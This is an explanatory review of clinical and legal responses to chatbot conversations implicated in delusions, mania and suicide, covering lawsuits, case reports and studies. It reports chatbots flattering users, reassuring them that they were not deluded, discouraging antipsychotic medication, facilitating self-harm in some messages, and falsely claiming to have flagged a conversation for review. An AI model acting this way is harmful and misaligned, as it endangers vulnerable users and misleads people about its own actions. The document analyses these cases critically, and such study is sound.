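# Clinical and legal responses to chatbot conversations implicated in psychiatric crises

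## Chatbots, psychiatric crises and the terms used

Since 2023, patients, relatives and clinicians have linked long conversations with AI chatbots to delusions, mania, suicide and, in a few cases, killings. Psychiatrists have started to describe these patients in medical journals and to ask patients in the clinic about their chatbot use. Some families have sued chatbot companies, and companies and lawmakers are working out what should happen when a user is in danger. Much of the discussion uses the term "AI psychosis", though people mean quite different things by it.

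### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. The model takes a stretch of text, calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds a likely one, and repeats this with the lengthened text until the reply is complete. The starting text normally includes the conversation so far, so after several hours of talk about a secret mission, more talk about the mission is a likely continuation. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, stress that a chatbot's reply can sound empathic or authoritative without being based on verified facts.

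Companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

By default, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Companies add memory by storing notes about the user, or past conversations, and putting the relevant parts into the text the model works from. Someone who mentioned a divorce in March may therefore get a reply in June that takes it into account. Kumari and Otermans (2026) argue in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in a British psychiatry journal, that these remembered details can give a false impression that the chatbot understands the user and shares their beliefs.

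Companies offer general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for almost any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is designed or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user and typically has a name and a personality. Both kinds can use the same underlying technology, and users often ignore the distinction. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a ranking in which "therapy and companionship" was the most common reported use of AI in 2025. Many of the best-known cases of delusion involve ChatGPT, a general assistant.

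### The psychiatric terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. A student who hears a voice criticising her in an empty room, and whose sentences no longer connect logically, is probably psychotic. In *Understanding Psychosis*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) says that psychosis can accompany schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, and that sleep loss, some prescription medicines and alcohol or drug misuse can also cause it. It often begins between the late teens and the mid-20s. Clinicians call a person's first psychotic illness first-episode psychosis.

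In the clinical sense, a hallucination is seeing or hearing something that others do not. Computer scientists also use the word for a false statement in a chatbot's output, though no perception is involved. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that critics find this second use imprecise and stigmatising.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against clear evidence and that others in the person's culture do not share, for example that people on television are sending the viewer special messages. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?* that clinicians in his field rate a person's conviction from 0 to 6. Ordinary people with an odd idea or two typically score 1 or 2. From 3 to 5, the belief is a problem but the person still has some doubt. Only a 6,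 complete conviction, counts as a delusion.

Girgis adds that psychosis at complete conviction is not reversible, though medication can control it. NIMH is less pessimistic, saying that recovery is possible with early diagnosis and treatment and that some people who get early treatment never have another episode. Girgis's spectrum is useful even without the claim about irreversibility.

Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood with little sleep, sometimes with delusions. For example, a manic man might sleep two hours a night for a week, talk too fast to follow and believe that he has special powers. NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder* notes that psychotic symptoms tend to match the person's mood, so a manic person may believe they are famous, while a depressed person may believe they are financially ruined. Many of the reported chatbot delusions are grandiose, such as the belief that one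 has made a world-changing discovery or has a divine mission. Mania could explain some of these delusions and the hours of typing at night.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. A woman who often wishes that she would not wake up, but does not intend to act, has suicidal ideation. Researchers disagree over whether planning is part of suicidal ideation or a separate stage, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. A person can have suicidal thoughts without having delusions.

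### Østergaard's hypothesis and the label "AI psychosis"

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested a link between chatbots and delusions in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, before anyone had verified a case. He had tried ChatGPT himself and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

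*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) sets out Østergaard's reasoning. Using a chatbot feels like talking to someone, yet the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought the strain of holding both impressions at once, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, might set off psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the replies went along with far-fetched ideas. Few users know how the software works, which leaves further room for suspicion. The examples he invented for clinicians to watch for include a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet's climate.

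The hypothesis was limited to people already prone to psychosis, a point that later coverage often left out. After the editorial came out, users and relatives began writing to Østergaard with stories much like the ones he had invented, and he returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). He told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but added that his personal opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it.

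By then the press was calling the phenomenon "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told *The Washington Post* that no diagnostic manual contains the term, but that people had coined it in response to a real and worrying pattern (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Researchers who use the term tend to qualify it too. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, call it a "descriptive and heuristic label" and say that they make no causal claims.

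Clinicians have several complaints about the term "AI psychosis". Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that it implies AI causes the psychosis, and he prefers "AI-associated psychosis". He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign. It could also make an episode worse or make it start sooner.

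Others object to the word "psychosis". According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his team found clear delusions in the reported cases they collected, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a more chronic psychotic disorder. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated delusions". This narrower term fits most of the published accounts, but clinicians have since described a woman who heard the voices of characters from an AI storytelling platform.

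Carlbring and Andersson doubt that there is a new illness to name. People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for generations. Carlbring and Andersson do think something has changed, because a chatbot, unlike a film or a book, answers the user, and usually agreeably.

The most damaging complaint is that the label is too broad. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says that it now gets attached to any case involving AI. If chatbots have brought on psychosis in some patients, their cases are hard to distinguish from the rest. Sarma's wording removes the causal claim but does not solve this problem.

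Torous and two others propose classifying cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, and an amplifier if it worsens symptoms in someone who has had them before. It is a co-author if its replies help to build a story over time that pushes the user towards risky acts, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself, such as a belief that it is conscious or has supernatural powers. Only the catalyst role matches what most readers take "AI psychosis" to mean, and Torous thinks it is very rare and very hard to prove. The categories can overlap, since a chatbot can be the object of a delusion and also amplify it, but clinicians can still use them to clarify whether they are talking about the same thing.

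### Four situations that share the label

Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, notes that writers have applied the term "AI psychosis" to delusions, unhealthy romantic attachments, self-harm, suicide and murder. These are different problems, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

The first is a delusion that grows in conversation. A user brings an unusual idea, the chatbot's replies develop it, and the user becomes more convinced. Girgis thinks the chatbot mostly reinforces an idea the user already had, raising their conviction from, say, 20 to 30 per cent, and that the serious step is the last one, to certainty. The user usually feels well, even elated, and does not ask for help, so software that looks for expressions of distress could miss the whole episode.

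Cases in which a chatbot responds badly to suicidal thinking differ from cases of delusion. The user may see the world accurately and say plainly that they want to die. The questions are whether the chatbot detected the danger and whether its replies directed the user towards help or reinforced the suicidal thinking. Girgis says that this is "technically not AI psychosis", but he groups the two together because he thinks they involve the same reinforcement.

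Emotional dependence need not involve a false belief or immediate danger. Sarma's group is writing a screening questionnaire for problematic chatbot use. One part, on what the group calls relational dependence, has questions about whether the person prefers the chatbot to family and friends and feels that it understands them better than anyone else. Sarma says that no such answer is a problem by itself, but a combination of them may be. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported in 2026 that psychologists surveyed by the American Psychological Association also named dependence as a separate concern, alongside misinformation and the encouragement of self-harm.

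When a crisis leads to violence towards others, the victim may never have used the chatbot. Torous cites a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot's replies had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention press accounts of stalking, harassment and domestic abuse that grew out of romantic or paranoid delusions. Such cases, unlike most others, raise the question of whether a company that could see the conversation should have alerted someone.

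A case can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, a man may become paranoid over months of conversation with a chatbot, then kill a relative and then himself. Anyone who sues over the deaths will probably describe all of this as a single course of events.

### What each kind of record can show

Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from court filings, which the parties wrote to win their lawsuits. As evidence of what a chatbot did to a person, the sources rank roughly in this order, from weakest to strongest: court complaints, companies' answers to those complaints, news reports, clinical case reports, studies of health records, and experiments.

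A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is one side's untested account. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which facts and passages of conversation to include. In the early stages, a US judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a ruling that lets a case proceed is not a finding that the events happened. The company's answer to the complaint is equally partisan, but it deserves slightly more weight because the company usually holds the full conversation logs and because whatever it admits is no longer in dispute. Logs filed by either side deserve more weight than the arguments around them, though an excerpt may omit a warning or earlier messages.

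A reporter can interview both sides and read the logs independently, so a good news report is better evidence than either side's account. But reporters seldom have the medical record. Torous warns that press accounts may lack facts that would change how a case is interpreted, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

Clinicians who write a case report have examined the patient, so they can report other possible causes. Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise a report about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors knew she had been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which might have contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) names a rival cause in its title and includes parts of the conversations so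 that readers can judge the chatbot's replies. A case report still cannot show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

Psychiatric News reports in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classified 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but the clinicians found no evidence that these patients had used a generative AI system. Anyone counting cases from headlines could easily have merged the two groups. Such studies are limited because health records contain only what clinicians thought to ask about and write down.

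Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause because researchers set the conditions themselves, but the experiments so far have mostly tested software. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT psychotic and ordinary prompts. According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, all the versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic prompts and did significantly better on the ordinary ones. Clegg describes a similar test that ran 16 simulated conversations on a range of models. Neither test involved patients, so while both are strong evidence about what chatbots produce, they provide little evidence about who falls ill as a result. Østergaard has called for experiments that would measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot.

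So far, little research exists at the upper end of this ranking. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh was a test with simulated users.

### Timeline

- August 2023: Østergaard warns in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis.
- Spring 2025: OpenAI updates GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in a way that critics call overly sycophantic, and, as Dolan notes, monthly views of Østergaard's editorial climb from about 100 to more than 1,300 as press coverage grows.
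- August 2025: *The Wall Street Journal* reports on a killing and suicide in Connecticut by a man whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT appears to have confirmed over long conversations.
- November 2025: Plaintiffs file several lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of driving users to suicide and delusions.
- 25 March 2026: *JAMA Psychiatry* publishes the experiment by Shen and colleagues on ChatGPT's replies to psychotic prompts.
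- 7 October 2026: The same journal publishes the Vanderbilt study of health records.

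## The documented cases and the records behind them

The best-known cases come from lawsuits, and most ended in a death. Doctors have described other, unnamed patients, most of whom recovered.

### Cases from lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service where users talk with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in her complaint that he formed a romantic attachment to one of the characters and withdrew from the people around him. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder a few months before he died, when he had already been using the service for some time. Garcia sued in October 2024. Her lawyers call the case the country's first wrongful-death suit of this kind against an AI company, in a petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order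 Re* (2026). The public has seen the conversations mostly through excerpts that her lawyers chose. The judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled, so a trial is unlikely to test Garcia's account.

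Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and history homework. The *Complaint* (2025) that the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents describes him as an ambitious student who was thinking about medical school. By late autumn he was telling ChatGPT that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him. He died on 11 April 2025.

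Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems found 377 messages that met the company's definition of self-harm content, according to the same report.

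The first two numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Adam's father saw replies like that in the transcripts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and the parents' lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory. The 377 messages matter more because, if OpenAI's software flagged them at the time, as the parents allege, the company had a warning while Adam was still alive. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and has replied in court that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT.

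In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to her estate's lawsuit, Adams had never used ChatGPT. Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos that showed him scrolling through his conversations with it. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said that he had a divine purpose. ChatGPT also supported his beliefs that a printer in the house was spying on him and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him.

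These videos are unusually good evidence because Soelberg made them before any lawyer was involved, but he chose what to show. Collins and colleagues note that the conversations he made public include no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegations.

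Nobody in the litigation claims that Soelberg was well before he encountered GPT-4o, and his mother's estate describes him as already mentally unstable by then. Hagens Berman, the law firm bringing a second suit over the deaths, dates the start of his decline to about 2018. He then divorced, moved in with his mother and showed signs of unsafe drinking.

Allan Brooks, the 48-year-old founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, survived. He had used ChatGPT for about two years to draft emails and find recipes when, in May 2025, he asked it for a simple explanation of pi. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, describes what followed. ChatGPT's replies praised his ideas about numbers, named them "chronoarithmics" and claimed the ideas could crack the encryption behind global payments. Brooks wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian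 Mounted Police. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day, and forgot to eat.

By his lawyers' count, Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. When he mentioned that his brother suspected mania, its reply included "You're not manic. You're not delusional." He finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and his belief in them began to collapse. He alleges lasting damage to his career, finances and relationships, and says he had no earlier mental illness. His complaint does not mention drug use.

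A later article in Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all of Brooks's conversations. Brooks had asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler also ran one conversation, with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, through OpenAI's own software for spotting replies that might feed a delusion. The software marked 83 per cent of the messages as over-validating the user and more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was unique. Adler noted that the rates varied by conversation, so these figures don't describe the whole three weeks.

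The newest of these lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists it among 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT then introduced bleak philosophical ideas without his asking. In late March he told it about suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

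Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias was healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is the lawyers' summary of the investigation, not a police document. His father speaks of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", far less than Brooks's 300 hours. With so little conversation, whatever else was happening in the boy's life matters more, and a complaint is a poor source for that. The case may also concern a newer model, since Mathias died eight months after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which it designed partly to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

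### Cases from doctors

Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. He then began asking it deeply personal questions, at first for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, with delusions of grandeur and delusions of reference (beliefs that unrelated events have a special meaning for oneself). Shortly after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe. The two psychiatrists report that ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs.

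The man contacted several politicians, became increasingly erratic and agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Staff there gave him benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, against his will. The mania and delusions faded after he went home, and seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Of these cases, this one has the fewest alternative explanations. The man had no history of drug use or physical illness, and neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. But he was at an age when psychotic illnesses often first appear, and people with bipolar disorder can go much longer than seven months between episodes. In 2023, Østergaard had predicted cases like this one, so he is not a neutral observer.

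Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness, though he was under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier. He slept about five hours in total over the six nights after the event. He spent much of that week using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

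His doctors had a transcript that ran from shortly after the drug use until he was waiting in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had just prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice.

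Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. He improved over two weeks in hospital, and his remaining symptoms cleared during a later six-week stay at a private unit. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Their evidence that ChatGPT gave harmful advice is much stronger than their evidence that it made him ill. They found no sign in the transcript that he had asked ChatGPT to be supportive, but they could not rule out that he did so in another chat.

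The youngest patient is a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department in Britain. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that she had had a week of cold symptoms, complete insomnia, intermittent confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with an unnamed chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that a peer she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

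She also had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever. In a child who is confused and hearing voices, these can be signs of a brain infection or another physical illness, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive tests. They found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina still thinks she probably had a virus, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks on olanzapine and a short course of benzodiazepines. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

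The girl had many other risk factors. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. She was lonely, other children had bullied her, and she was under pressure at school. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, "like a replacement friend".

### How the cases compare

| Person | Period of use before the crisis | Earlier mental illness | Other risks on record | Access to the conversations |
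|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, 14 | About ten months | Anxiety and a mood disorder, diagnosed after he began using the service | Withdrawal from other people | Excerpts, mostly from lawyers |
| Raine, 16 | About seven months | Disputed | Loneliness, bereavement | Family has transcripts; lawyers published excerpts |
| Soelberg, 56 | Months | Yes, from about 2018 | Drinking, divorce | Hours of his own videos; the estate says it lacks the full log |
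| Brooks, 48 | Three weeks, after two years of ordinary use | None, by his account | Little sleep, missed meals | Adler read everything; lawyers published excerpts |
| Habib, 15 | Three months, after ordinary use since 2023 | None, by his family's account | None reported | Lawyers' and father's account |
| Man in his twenties | Eight weeks | None | None reported | Psychiatrists' summary |
| Man in his thirties | About a week | None | Several drugs, severe sleep loss, debt | Psychiatrists have a transcript and published excerpts |
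| Girl, 13 | Three months | Anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts | Insomnia, caffeine, probable virus, bullying, family history | Doctor's summary |

Four of the eight had no reported mental illness, but these reports are not equally reliable. Psychiatrists examined the two men and took their histories. Brooks gave his own history, and Mathias Habib's comes from his father and the family's lawyers. Parents can easily miss suicidal thoughts in a teenager. Adam Raine told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months, and his parents allege that it encouraged him to keep them secret.

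A clean psychiatric history also does not rule out an underlying disorder, because everyone with bipolar disorder has a first episode. The 13-year-old's diagnosis became clearer only with the depression that followed. If her doctors had lost touch with her after the first three weeks, her case might have been published as mania brought on by a chatbot. Setzer was diagnosed after he had started using Character.AI, so his diagnosis could reflect an older problem, an effect of the use, or both.

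Only one patient had recently taken a large amount of drugs. Sleep loss was more common. The man in his thirties and the girl had hardly slept, and one of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks describes him as "barely sleeping". The sleep loss is hard to interpret because it can set off mania, mania stops people sleeping, and a chatbot gives people who are awake something to do at any hour of the night.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 26-year-old woman who believed she could talk to her dead brother recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic. After she went home, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she returned to ChatGPT. She found the newer model, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate", but three months later she fell ill again after losing sleep while travelling. Her experience with GPT-5 makes the chatbot's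 agreeableness a less convincing explanation for the relapse, but it doesn't settle the cause, because the stimulant, the missing antipsychotic and the lost sleep are all plausible.

Isolation is also hard to interpret. The girl was lonely before she found the chatbot. Brooks had sons, friends and a brother he confided in, and he pulled away from his family only after the conversations had come to take up most of his time. The man in his thirties had a partner and a friend who took him to hospital. In a statement for the case report, he wrote that he had grown attached to the chatbot and started ignoring his family, friends and doctors. For these two men, isolation looks more like part of the crisis than something that made them vulnerable to it.

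None of the conversations appears to be public in full. Those of Brooks and the man in his thirties are the best documented, because someone other than a plaintiff's lawyer read a long, continuous record and published parts of it. In both, ChatGPT repeatedly reassured a user who had asked directly whether he was unwell or deluded. For the man in his twenties and the girl, readers have to trust the doctors' descriptions. Munkholm and Østergaard may well be right that ChatGPT consistently strengthened their patient's beliefs, but without the messages nobody else can check how often it disagreed with him or what he had asked it to do.

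### How lawyers, journalists and doctors select the cases

Three organisations handled all five lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, brought the Setzer, Brooks and Habib suits. Tech Justice Law also prepared the Raine complaint with Edelson PC, which later represented Suzanne Adams's estate. According to their petition to coordinate the California lawsuits, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI by November 2025, and were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. The San Francisco Focal put the number of coordinated suits against OpenAI at 33 in December 2026.

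The complaints are similar partly because of the people who wrote them. The petition attributes all five deaths it covers to the same harms, "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". One of the five is Adam Raine's, although his parents' complaint is about suicidal thinking, not delusions. The petition also gives the age of another user who died, Joshua Enneking, as 32 in one place and 26 in another. Small errors like this are common in legal papers, but they are a reason not to treat such documents as case histories.

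Lawyers also turn people away. Tech Observer reports that a man named Hebert sued OpenAI without a lawyer in May 2026 after approaching several of the firms already involved in the coordinated cases. He says none of them took him on. The firms do not publish their criteria, but US plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, so they have good reason to prefer a client with a grave loss, a saved conversation and no psychiatric history for the defence to point to. If they select clients this way, the number of plaintiffs with no psychiatric history is weak evidence of how often chatbots harm people who were previously well. The Soelberg case is an exception, perhaps because the victim was his mother.

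Journalists favour many of the same cases. A reporter needs a conversation to quote or a relative who will talk, and an editor is more likely to run a story about a killing than one about a short period of distress. Soelberg's videos allowed reporters to cover his case without anyone's cooperation. After a case is reported, other families who recognise their own experience in it contact the same reporters and lawyers, who then find more cases of the same kind.

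Doctors publish unusual cases, and they generally need the patient's consent, which is easier to get from someone who has recovered. All three patients in their reports recovered, while four of the five lawsuits concern deaths. This difference comes largely from who writes each kind of record, so it is very weak evidence of how dangerous such a crisis is or how well treatment works.

Uneventful cases are missing from both groups. After he recovered, the man in his thirties put one of his old prompts into a different language model, possibly from another company, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. If someone gets that reply in the first week and follows the advice, the case won't lead to a lawsuit or a news story.

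## How a conversation can reinforce a delusion or suicidal thinking

Most researchers who have tried to explain these cases describe a loop. A user voices an odd or hopeless idea, and the chatbot affirms it and adds detail. The text of the conversation, and sometimes a memory feature, carries the idea into later replies. The user comes back more often, sees fewer people who might disagree, grows surer of the idea, and states it more strongly in the next message. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares the loop to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and each keeps the other believing it.

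There is plenty of evidence that chatbots affirm false beliefs, but much less that this affirmation makes anyone ill.

### How the conversation starts

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role play or long collaborations on an ambitious theory. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Morrin and colleagues found a similar progression from practical use to fixation in about 15 cases gathered from case reports and the press.

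Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that useful early answers build trust, and that people are more willing to mention unusual ideas when they don't fear being judged. Someone who has had months of good help with spreadsheets has some reason to trust the chatbot's next answer, even if the question is about telepathy.

A suicidal user may begin a conversation already believing something like "nothing will ever get better". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) cites research in which loneliness and negative emotions predicted that people would start talking to a chatbot, so some users are already low when they send their first message.

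### Why the chatbot agrees

Sycophancy comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots using people's ratings of their replies. Companies use these ratings as a proxy for whether replies are accurate, safe and good for the user in the long run. But agreement feels good immediately, so it can earn a high rating even if it supports a false belief whose harm may not appear for weeks.

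Suppose a user writes that he has found a flaw in Einstein's theory. One reply calls this exciting and asks for more, and another points out a mistake in his third equation. If people even slightly prefer the first kind of reply over thousands of such comparisons, the model learns to flatter, even though no one intended it. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure and compare it to judging academics by their citation counts. They also mention a study in which training meant to make a model more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate incorrect beliefs.

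On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users posted examples of extravagant flattery. The company said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

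When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that was still fairly agreeable. Allan Brooks's three weeks of supposed mathematical discoveries began in May, after the withdrawal.

Agreement is also more likely when the user is vague. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test in which chatbots reinforced delusions more often when simulated users only hinted at them than when the users stated them openly. This matters because people rarely announce a delusion as such.

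### What 19 users' chat logs contain

The largest study of real conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which has 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

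The team read samples of the logs and listed 28 things to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each item fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of seven or more usually counted as a match, but the threshold was nine for messages about harm.

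The researchers checked the software by labelling 560 messages themselves, and agreed with it 78 per cent of the time. In the half that were chosen at random, the software found 49 matches and the researchers found 25. Many of the study's rates are therefore probably too high.

The software classified 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages as giving grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2 per cent as implying that the chatbot was sentient. It classified 15.5 per cent of user messages as showing delusional thinking. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Both figures are less alarming than they seem, because the category includes summarising what the user has just written, which therapists also do.

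The figures on suicide and violence are more reliable, since two researchers read every message the software had flagged. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing thoughts of violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases, which is often appropriate. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4 per cent, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

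After violent messages, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3 per cent and 17 per cent, and does not explain the difference.

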